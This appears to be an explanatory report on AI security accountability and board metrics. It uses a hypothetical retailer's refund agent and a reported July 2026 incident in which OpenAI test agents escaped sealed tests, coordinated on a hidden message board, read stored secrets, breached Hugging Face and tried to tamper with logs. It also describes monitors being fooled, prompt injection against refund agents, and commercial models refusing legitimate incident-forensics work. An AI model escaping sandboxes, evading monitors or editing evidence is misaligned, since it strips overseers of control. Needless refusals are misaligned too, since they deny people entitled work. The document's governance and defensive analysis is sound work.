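The limits on a test have to be technical as well as written. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company's models broke into the real systems of three outside organisations during tests. The retailer's testers should work on a copy of the order system that has no connection to real payments. The retailer also needs the developer's permission, because it is attacking a rented model and, as Sinha and colleagues found, leading providers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith research.

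Telling others about security flaws matters because many companies rent the same models. Sinha and colleagues cite a flaw that let outsiders extract training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

Some researchers want separate reporting centres and reward schemes for AI flaws because they think AI differs too much from ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it involves AI. For the retailer, testing the agent and its other systems together is better, since a fraudster who can't fool the agent may try to steal a support worker's password.

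### Who commissions, fixes and releases

The CISO is accountable for adversarial testing, so they should commission it and pay for it from their own budget. The product team can raise concerns but shouldn't choose the attacks. About seven in ten organisations in the IANS survey had never done adversarial testing on their AI.

Each finding then needs one accountable owner. Engineering fixes permissions and code, and the product team fixes instructions. The retailer can't fix a weakness inside the rented model, so the head of engineering should own the workaround, such as a lower refund limit, while security reports the flaw to the developer. The testers' job includes demonstrating the problem and arguing fairly for its severity, and the host has to work with them on a remedy.

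The head of product may release a version with an unresolved finding only by signing a risk acceptance under the retailer's usual rules. Majumdar and colleagues agree that an organisation needn't address every risk its testers find, but must rank the findings and check that each fix works without causing new problems. If customers already use the affected version, the security team can stop the agent while the head of product decides.

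### Repair time and repeat findings

Repair time should run from the day the testers confirm a finding to the day the live system passes a retest. Suppose testers confirm on March 1 that the agent will pay refunds into a stranger's account. Engineering adds a filter rule on March 4 and closes the ticket. On March 6 testers reword the attack and it succeeds again, so engineering changes the refund tool to pay only the original account, and the system passes a retest on March 20. The repair took 19 days, but the ticket records only three. If the retailer also lowered the refund limit on March 1, it should record that date separately, because the lower limit reduced the possible loss before the repair was complete.

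Average repair time leaves out findings that are still open, just as average detection time leaves out undetected incidents. A report should therefore list the age of every open finding next to the average. It should also count accepted risks separately from repairs. Otherwise, a team could improve its figures by getting risks signed off instead of fixing them.

Repeat findings are harder to count, because prompt injection may never go away completely. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating such a flaw as a class and each specific case as a separate vulnerability. Every successful prompt injection would be a repeat if the retailer counted by class, but almost none would be if it counted each wording separately. A useful middle level is to count by the harmful result and the part of the system that allowed it, such as "the refund tool paid an account that wasn't the customer's".

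Suppose six months of tests produce 20 findings at this level, and five match problems that the retailer had recorded as fixed, a repeat rate of 25%. The five cases deserve more attention than the percentage because they may share a cause. If the earlier fix in all five was a filter rule or a new line in the system prompt, the retailer should stop accepting such changes as repairs for anything that can move money.

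## How do the leading AI developers assign responsibility, and what did the July 2026 incident show?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, face the same problems as the retailer, but with far more powerful agents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI staff had seen the first warning more than six weeks earlier. The company had committees to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, but it was less clear who should stop a test when its agents misbehaved.

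### What is different about a frontier developer

The retailer rents its model, so it has no weights to protect. At a frontier developer, a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's filters. Researchers need access to the weights to do their jobs, so the company also has to guard against its own staff. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy now calls for security against insiders and recommends that the whole industry extend this to chief executives, which would require security chiefs to limit what their own bosses can do.

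Frontier developers also run models before testing is finished. To measure how well a model can hack, researchers let it try in a sealed environment, with some safeguards off so that the result reflects its full ability. A hacking alert may therefore mean only that a test is under way.

When an AI agent breaks out of a test, several specialist teams have reason to handle the response. Security staff protect the network and the model weights, safety staff assess whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and alignment researchers study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Security staff see the breakout as an intrusion with no outside attacker, while alignment researchers see a model that has learned to cheat. OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2026 technical report on the incident that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

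### Who decides what at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's report describes two bodies above the teams. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses what models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then advises the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security independently of management. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and the board can reverse it.

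According to thezvi, Anthropic's scaling policy lets the "CSO", the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust veto a big advance in capabilities at certain points. The trust is a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of the company's directors. "CSO" here probably means chief science officer, not chief security officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who held that title, took charge of the scaling policy in 2024. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, says he leads "much of our safety work" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An outsider would struggle to tell which of them is accountable for a failure.

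The vetoes may also be weaker than they look. thezvi points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and reads it as a plan that depends on trust, not as a set of commitments.

Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a corporate governance body approves the response plan for a model that reaches a warning threshold. The framework gives three councils as examples, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. This leaves room to choose the right experts for each case, but outsiders can't tell from the framework which council is accountable.

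In all three companies, the formal chain of responsibility appears to run through executives, safety bodies and boards, without giving the security chief a deciding vote. This is close to the arrangement recommended for the retailer. But these chains are designed for large decisions that can wait for a meeting, and they don't establish who may stop a test on a Saturday.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

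OpenAI's preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. A spokesperson said that its preparedness team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

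In both accounts, each subject has its own leader, but the accounts differ on whether those leaders and their staff still form a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now has the whole picture, and OpenAI partly answered this by naming one executive over all three subjects. If Jain has the authority to overrule the three leaders, OpenAI still has an accountable owner for this work, even if the responsible team is gone, but a reporting line alone doesn't establish that she has that authority.

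### What the EU and California require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that five to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations for those models. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

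Each signatory must write a framework for managing "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The framework must describe how the company assigns responsibility for assessing and reducing these risks. The code's eighth commitment divides this responsibility into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These roughly match a board and the three lines model. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the people responsible must also get appropriate resources.

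The code commits signatories to protecting their models and the hardware they run on against digital and physical attack, including by insiders. It also commits them to tracking and reporting serious incidents. They must file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, a deadline that speeds up reporting but not detection.

The public sees little of this. CSET criticises the code because it requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances.

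California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights, how they respond to critical safety incidents and how their internal governance ensures that they follow the framework. The framework must also address catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

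The two sets of rules differ most on internal use. The EU code requires a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and only lighter checks throughout development. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. California's law covers such models if they are large enough, but a company can satisfy it on paper with a weak framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" contains nothing binding about internal deployment.

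After the incident, the US congressman Suhas Subramanyam said that reporting such events was still voluntary, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. That is too broad, because California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but he may be right about this incident. The law's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. Otherwise, the incident would count only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July agents met that test.

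### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's report. Outside investigators examined only the week of the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of May and June. The investigators calculated that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI confirmed the figure, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*.

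| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw disallowed internet access, and an agent using an improvised message board |
| June 26–27 | Took over an internal service that supplies software to tests | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that stopping the run was not required |
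| July 4–7 | Overloaded the same service until it failed | An alert on July 5 led staff to find the takeover, rebuild the service and revoke credentials; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | No response until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | No response until July 19 |
| July 16–17 | – | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
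| July 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | – | Staff linked the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI announced the incident publicly on July 21.

### How long did detection take?

As with the retailer's refund fraud, the answer depends on the start and end points.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
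| First disallowed internet access, May 26 | Alert, July 19 | 54 days |
| First security alert, June 27 | Alert, July 19 | 22 days |
| Internet access after the repairs, July 8 | Alert, July 19 | 11 days |
| First break-in at Hugging Face, July 11 | Link to OpenAI's agents, July 20 | 9 days |
| Takeover of the internal service, June 26 | Alert, June 27 | About 1 day |

The 11-day figure is fair if the July attack counts as a separate incident that began after the repairs, but 54 days fits better if the incident was OpenAI's agents being able to reach the internet when they were not supposed to. The longer figure is a better measure of the company's control over its tests, because the agents did the same forbidden thing in May and July. It also includes the period when a warning could have helped most.

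A tool flagged suspicious activity about a day after the takeover, which would look like an excellent detection time on a dashboard. People investigated and connected the activity to a particular test and to the agents' message board, but then advised that the test didn't need to stop. In the terms of Iyer's framework, the alarm worked, but authority and ownership failed.

Staff responded more strongly to the July 5 alert and formally opened a security incident. If that counts as recognition, detection took 40 days from May 26. But staff treated the problem as the takeover of an internal service. They had a rebuilt service running less than six hours after opening the incident. A report on repair times would also count that as a fast repair, even though the agents were back on the internet less than two days later.

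OpenAI says the agents used a different, previously unknown flaw the second time. A team that counts findings by flaw would therefore record two unrelated problems, and a retest that checked only for the old flaw would have passed. A team that counts by harmful result, as suggested for the retailer's tests, would record July 8 as a repeat finding, because agents in a sealed test had again reached the internet through the same service.

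### Why the early signals did not stop the tests

By July 5, several people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem. One team had noticed internet access in May, and the staff who investigated in June knew about the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or why communication between agents mattered. The people who noticed the problem didn't have the whole picture or didn't have the authority to act on it. That is a more accurate account than the Indian Express's, which said the hacking went on for two months "without anyone realizing".

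The EU code already covered this. According to one of its introductory passages, information from the lead-up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and some of it may be lost before the company realises what has happened. The code therefore states that companies should keep track of such information before an incident.

The decision on June 27 is the hardest to judge. OpenAI admits in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". But its staff may have seen many similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, and a hacking alarm during a hacking test is not surprising in itself. If they had stopped every test that set off such an alarm, OpenAI could have tested very little.

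Still, if OpenAI had stopped this test, it would have lost only some computing time and a few days of research, and no sales. An agent that attacks the system around the test instead of the target inside it has also left the test's scope, whatever its intentions. On-call staff should therefore have been expected to stop the run unless they had a reason to let it continue.

The decision to resume on July 7 may have mattered more. Staff had much better evidence than on June 27, because they had just found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They also had time to think, because the tests were already off. OpenAI's report doesn't name who approved the restart. At the retailer, the head of product makes that decision and must hear from the CISO first. A similar rule at OpenAI might have revealed the May observation if it had required someone to ask every team what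 it had seen.

On July 19, staff did decide to stop, but they took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to start doing so. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created a new administrator account. Diagnosis probably accounted for part of the delay, since OpenAI only later connected the alert to the hacking tests.

By July 23, staff had reported shutting down everything that used the prototype's family of models, but six days later they found another version still running. A company needs an inventory of its models both to stop them all and to calculate coverage.

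### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday to Wednesday, detection took two to four days from the first break-in on July 11. OpenAI took eight days from the same break-in to notice anything, and nine to make the connection.

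The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Hugging Face saw an outsider in its live systems, where no one should have been running attacks, while OpenAI saw its own agents doing something close to what the test required. Alarms triggered by hacking are therefore less useful at a company that runs hacking tests. An alarm for outcomes, like the one suggested for the retailer's refunds, would work better, because a sealed test should never send traffic to the open internet, whatever the test is about.

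Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and combining several signals revealed the attack. It then had AI agents reconstruct the events from a log of more than 17,000 entries, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use a model it could run on its own computers, and it advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

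After the attack, which had spread over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 also fell on weekends. This may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to test on-call arrangements on a Sunday.

Each company also had evidence the other needed. Hugging Face's records contained the address of OpenAI's internal service, and the files OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it asked only whether its data was safe. The companies made the connection three days later, when OpenAI's staff found the credentials and called again.

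Some incidents at other developers took longer to come to light. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside organisation's machine during a test in January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in September. The model had internet access because the test, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was misconfigured. Anthropic took at most eight months to detect the attack, and may have found it some time before announcing it. The supplier is also a possible owner in this case, because either company could have checked the internet connection.

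### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is expanding its plan for AI safety incidents to include a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate and which teams must join the response. It will also clarify who may make decisions such as pausing a test, isolating a system, notifying outsiders or approving a restart. These decisions went wrong or took too long in June and July.

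The promise to specify teams is weaker than naming an accountable owner, because security, safety and alignment staff could all join a call and still leave it without a decision. The clearer decision rights would solve this if they assign each decision to one named person, but OpenAI's report doesn't give the names.

OpenAI's new time limits are more concrete. Its monitors read the models' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff who are paged can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

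On June 27, responders needed to be convinced that stopping was necessary, whereas under the new rule they would need to show that the alert was false, which it wasn't. This is an improvement only if the rule covers that kind of alert. The June alert came from an ordinary security tool, while the 30-minute rule appears in OpenAI's description of the system that monitors reasoning.

If staff meet both limits, at most an hour passes between the first flag and a pause. On July 19, a pause an hour after the alert would have come at 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. But staff would have had to know which tests to pause. OpenAI says it is developing tools to halt all tests of a given type at once, and a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

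Both limits start when a monitor flags something, so neither caps the total time to detection. If the monitor misses an agent's first steps, or doesn't cover the system where they happen, the agent can work for weeks before either limit starts.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on a separate incident, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours. Detection was far quicker than in July, but the halt was still slow. The 30-minute rule would have ended the run about two hours earlier, unless the reviewer had shown that the alert was false.

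OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, since the agents discussed their plans in writing, but OpenAI made the claim knowing what to look for. A page also might not have stopped the run, since staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. The agents had regained internet access three days before the breach, so a page one day before it would still have come late.

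Rules may not be enough if the staff who apply them feel pressure to keep a test running. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in the autumn, argues that the underlying problem is the companies' culture rather than specific rules. thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that determined people can get around any rule. The incident is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it, because unclear authority would explain the June decision equally well.

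### How far can outsiders check the monitoring?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI, has done most of the outside checks so far. The conditions it worked under have varied widely between checks.

| Check | What METR could see | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Anthropic's monitors, first half of 2026 | A researcher worked inside the company for weeks with access to its internal systems | Public results in general terms |
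| Hugging Face incident, July and August 2026 | Records of OpenAI's agents, on site for a few days | OpenAI set the terms and limited the scope to one week |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, July 21 to August 11, 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad public summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | No access to the systems it describes; Anthropic could veto publication |

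The last of these shows the difference between reading about monitoring and testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low, partly because the company monitors how its staff and agents use the models internally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review but didn't.

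Their best guess was that Anthropic is right about the risk, but mainly because its models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

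That last finding is the most useful for anyone who relies on a developer's published claims, because the public evidence gave too favourable an impression and only someone with the internal version could tell. Even then, the reviewers could judge only what Anthropic had written down, so they could not have found a gap that the company itself had missed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the example of a previously overlooked eleven-month gap, disclosed by Anthropic, in a classifier, a kind of automatic filter.

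Testing the monitors directly gives stronger evidence. In METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher at Anthropic acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned the attacks in private notes, and METR thinks monitors that could read those notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Since current models do most of their planning in text that a monitor can read, METR concluded that it would be very hard for these models to do the same, though this holds only where the monitors read all of that text.

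METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, found specific weaknesses when they checked OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one flaw could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affects its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. METR also estimated that the monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The estimate applies to the system on and before July 21, which OpenAI was already expanding, so the exercise neither confirms nor refutes the claim that present monitoring would have caught the July agents in time.

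Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the incident's investigators had too much material to read by hand in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed any. One investigator, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations.

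Logs can mislead human readers too, if agents can change them. The Business Times reported that one in five of the agents the investigators examined showed clear interest in manipulating evidence. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed altered the records its graders and monitors see. Rein argues that companies should still treat the systems that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, because monitoring is useless against an agent that can edit the record.

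Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research rather than monitoring, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. Similarly, publishing a description of how to fool a monitor would help attackers and possibly models.

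In October, Anthropic announced that METR researchers would get the same access as employees. Security practitioners quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* mostly welcomed this, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs warned that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones.

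Access won't help outsiders much if they have nothing definite to check. Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the incident but writes in a personal capacity, observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. Claims such as "risk is low" and "present monitoring would have caught it" are hard to test. A developer could instead state what share of its agents' actions its monitors read, and how often staff pause a run within an hour when somebody plants a fake breakout. An outsider with a few weeks of access could check both figures.

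## How do the numbers reach executives and boards, and what do they change?

The online retailer's logs contain far more detail than a board can use, so someone has to decide what to report. Suppose the customer service agent had 93,000 refund conversations in October and sent 1,860 refunds to a bank account other than the one used for the purchase. Support staff checked all 1,860 and found that 12, worth $900 in total, had gone to the wrong person. Nine of the 12 came within four days, after someone planted the same sentence in the delivery notes.

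| Step | The figure | Added | Dropped | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team's log, daily | 12 wrong refunds, each with its order, account and conversation | – | – | When the week's count passes five, a human starts approving every refund to a new account |
| CISO's review, monthly | 12 wrong refunds, up from three in September | The cause; a possible loss of $300,000 a day | Orders, accounts and conversations | Engineering will cap refunds to new accounts at $10,000 a day |
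| Board, quarterly | $900 lost; a possible loss of six times the company's limit for four days | The limit, which is $50,000 a day for any one system | The number of refunds; the planted sentence | Every agent that can spend money needs a daily cap before launch |

Nine of October's 12 wrong refunds share a cause, and without them the count would be three, the same as in September. The rise looks like a general decline if reported alone, so the CISO has to report the cause along with the count.

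The board needs both dollar figures, because a director who saw only the $900 would dismiss the problem, and one who saw only the $300,000 might think the money had already been lost. The board meets too rarely to make urgent decisions, so it sets a rule for all agents while the head of product deals with this agent.

### What a board can use

Security teams often send boards whatever is easiest to count. *A Tool to Help Boards Measure Cyber Resilience* describes how MIT researchers surveyed a wide range of technical and organisational indicators and concluded from the results that they were taking the wrong approach. Phishing exercise results, for example, are easy to report but don't help directors with oversight.

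In *Board-Level Cybersecurity Metrics*, part of a handbook for company directors, Williamson, Higgins and Sanna (2026) make management responsible for translating technical data into business terms. They suggest asking how often each major risk is likely to occur, how much it would cost, and how much financial loss the company is willing to accept.

*Beyond the Data Dump* (2026), by the technology research firm IDC, recommends separate measures for operational teams, managers and the board, with only six to ten for the board. The board's measures have to cover the whole company, so at most one would be about the retailer's agent. IDC also advises companies to buy software that produces all three sets, but a retailer with ten AI systems could start with a spreadsheet.

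Security specialists disagree about how much else directors want to know. In CSO Online's *Boards don’t need cyber metrics* (2026), Mike Hamilton of Pisces International says boards care only about money. Richard Bejtlich of the network security company Corelight has found that directors can follow operational figures, such as the number of intrusions, if they also hear what each one led to. Wendy Nather, an adviser at EPSD, wants boards to hear about things that can't be counted, including near misses and anything that changes the assumptions behind the security programme. The developer's update in May changed one of those assumptions, because the retailer learned from it that its agent can become easier to fool overnight. The board should hear that even if no money was lost.

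### Activity, performance and remaining risk

An activity measure counts what a team did, such as running 400 attacks on the agent. A performance measure shows how well something worked, such as how many of those attacks failed. A measure of remaining risk estimates what could still go wrong and what it would cost.

Activity figures help a manager plan the team's work, but they are a weak measure of safety. In ISACA's *Ten Bonus Questions with Theresa Payton* (2026), Payton, a former White House chief information officer, says directors aren't focused on the thousands of firewall pings a team blocked last Tuesday. A large number of blocked attacks could mean the defences are good or more people are attacking.

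A report that gives only the attack success rate can show an improvement while risk grows. Suppose engineers cut the agent's attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the product team then raises the refund limit from $100 to $500. The average loss per attack attempt rises from $1 to $2.50, and the possible loss per day rises from $300,000 to $1.5 million.

### A scorecard for the customer service agent

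The scorecard below has no activity measures. The thresholds are judgements, and the retailer should set its own before it sees any results.

| Measure | Accountable owner | Data source | Threshold | Decision when crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss per day | Head of product | Spending limits in the live code | Over $50,000 | The chief executive orders lower limits or accepts the risk |
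| Wrong refunds per week | Head of product | Support staff's checks | More than five | A human approves refunds to new accounts until someone fixes the cause |
| Successes among the 300 fixed attacks | Head of engineering | Security team's test report | More than three | The version waits unless the head of product signs a risk acceptance |
| Time an untested version has been live | CISO | Version records, matched to test reports | Over 24 hours | Engineering restores the last tested version or switches off refunds |
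| Planted tests recognised within an hour | CISO | Internal audit's list of planted tests | Under 75% | The CISO changes the alarms or the on-call rota, and no new agent launches until the figure recovers |
| Time to halt in the latest drill | Head of engineering | Customer service's record of the drill | Over ten minutes | Engineers fix the switch before they add any features |
| Age of the oldest open finding that could move money | Head of engineering | Security team's list of findings | Over 30 days | The head of product signs a risk acceptance or withdraws the feature |
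| Refunds traceable to a conversation, system prompt and model version | Head of engineering | Internal audit's random sample of 20 | Fewer than 20 | Engineers repair the logs before the next change to the agent |

The last column is the most important, because a figure doesn't belong on the scorecard if nobody can name a decision that would follow from it.

### Who should own a measure

A measure should belong to the person who can change the result. If the CISO owned the time to halt, she would answer for a payment queue that only engineers can rewrite. She could ask for a fix or dispute when timing should start, but she couldn't shorten the time herself. The head of engineering should own the measure because that person can schedule the work for next week.

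The figure for successful attacks is harder to assign because both engineering and product can affect it. The head of engineering owns it because her team writes the code that stops a fooled agent. If the product team rewrites the agent's instructions and the figure gets worse, the test run after the edit will show where the problem started, and the head of product has to fix the wording.

The CISO owns only two of the eight measures, but she has duties for all of them. She answers for whether the attack tests were hard enough, whether her team's figures are accurate, and whether the person who has to decide learned in time that a threshold had been crossed. She also has to recommend what to do. IDC likewise says that security leaders own the recommendation and the accountable business owner makes the risk decision. The CISO has done her job if she reports a $300,000 exposure and the chief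 executive accepts it, but not if her team missed the exposure because it tested only easy attacks.

### Does AI need new metrics?

Bernard Brantley, Corelight's CISO, told CSO Online that metrics for AI shouldn't differ from a company's standard ones. He thinks AI increases the scale and speed of familiar problems, such as intruders getting in, moving between systems and taking data. He says his team gave the work of fixing problems in one area to an AI agent, which cut the average time to fix them by 60%. An existing metric was enough to show this benefit, but the example is about using AI for defence, not securing an AI system. In August, *From Wi-Fi hack to CISO* (Deslandes, 2026) reported his similar argument that AI has not fundamentally changed attackers' methods.

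Ali Nouman, a security specialist writing for ISACA, argues that familiar dashboards reassure executives while exposure grows. He says patch rates and response times are based on the assumption that the set of systems is stable and attackers are human, and that neither is true for companies that use AI. He wants boards to ask what percentage of AI use is visible, how many of the company's accounts belong to machines, and which autonomous decisions nobody can audit.

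The scorecard gives each of them some support.

| Measures | Familiar equivalent | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss, time to halt, oldest open finding | The same measures for any payment system | Almost nothing |
| Wrong refunds, planted tests | Fraud checks, attack drills | The evidence may be in ordinary text |
| Time an untested version has been live | Checks on software releases | The developer can change the model without the retailer doing anything |
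| Successful attacks | Penetration tests | The same attack can fail once and then succeed, so testers need a rate |
| Traceable refunds | Activity logs | The log must include the instructions and the model version |

Most of the measures would look familiar to someone who had never worked with AI, as Brantley would expect. But a standard dashboard would have shown no problem with the update in May, because the agent became easier to fool without any unpatched flaw, intruder or alert. Only the measures of untested versions and successful attacks would have caught the change before money went missing, and a company that kept its old reports would have neither.

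Nouman's case against counting closed vulnerabilities and written policies is stronger than his case for the metrics he would use instead. He says metrics must predict the probability of a breach, but offers no evidence that his do. The number of machine accounts, for example, rises whenever a company adopts more AI, and doesn't show whether the agent's login can open every order. He also classifies mean time to respond as an activity measure, though it records how well a team performs.

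Bejtlich, Brantley's colleague, told CSO Online that he doesn't think there are any output-based metrics for AI yet, and that companies first have to establish where and how widely they use it. That second point is nearly the same as Nouman's question about visibility, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. The retailer should keep its standard measures, apply them to the agent, and add new ones only for changes the old ones can't detect.

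### When a measure becomes a target

People who have to meet a target can improve the number without improving what it measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the chief executive ties part of the head of product's bonus to having fewer than five wrong refunds a month. The head of product could make the agent harder to fool, but it would be quicker to have support staff record doubtful cases as goodwill payments. The reported number could then fall from 12 in October to 4 in November without the agent becoming any safer.

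One remedy is for the security team to test the reporting by slipping 20 invented wrong refunds into the cases that support staff check. If staff report eight of these (40%), the four real cases they reported suggest that there were about ten (4 / 0.4). The estimate is rough because so few cases were planted, and it assumes that staff are equally likely to report real and planted refunds, but it is good enough to show that four is too low. The retailer should also praise staff who report problems, as Nather recommends for phishing exercises.

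### Microsoft's bonuses

Microsoft tied executives' bonuses to security after a series of breaches, including a 2023 intrusion into its Exchange email service. According to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*, one third of the individual performance part of each bonus would depend on a review by the board's compensation committee, which would consider an independent outsider's opinion.

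Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) reports that in the first year, security counted for 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's annual cash bonus, and the board scored it at 140% out of a possible 200%. His target bonus was $7.5 million, so about $1.05 million of the $9.56 million bonus he received was for security. A score of zero would have cut his total pay of $96.4 million by about 1%.

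The way the board reached 140% is also hard to check. For the financial part of the bonus, Microsoft published a threshold, a target and a maximum, including a revenue target of $290.64 billion. For security, it described Nadella's activities, including dedicating the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the company's Secure Future Initiative, launching a European security programme and helping more than 700 rural hospitals. The statement also refers to "quantifiable progress" in areas such as detection and response but gives no quantities there. Security did get the lowest score of the three categories that the board judged this way, so the directors didn't just give every category full marks.

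A year later, Nadella's pay package fell about 6% to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, relays a report that weaker Xbox revenue helped reduce his cash bonus.

### Microsoft's deputy CISOs

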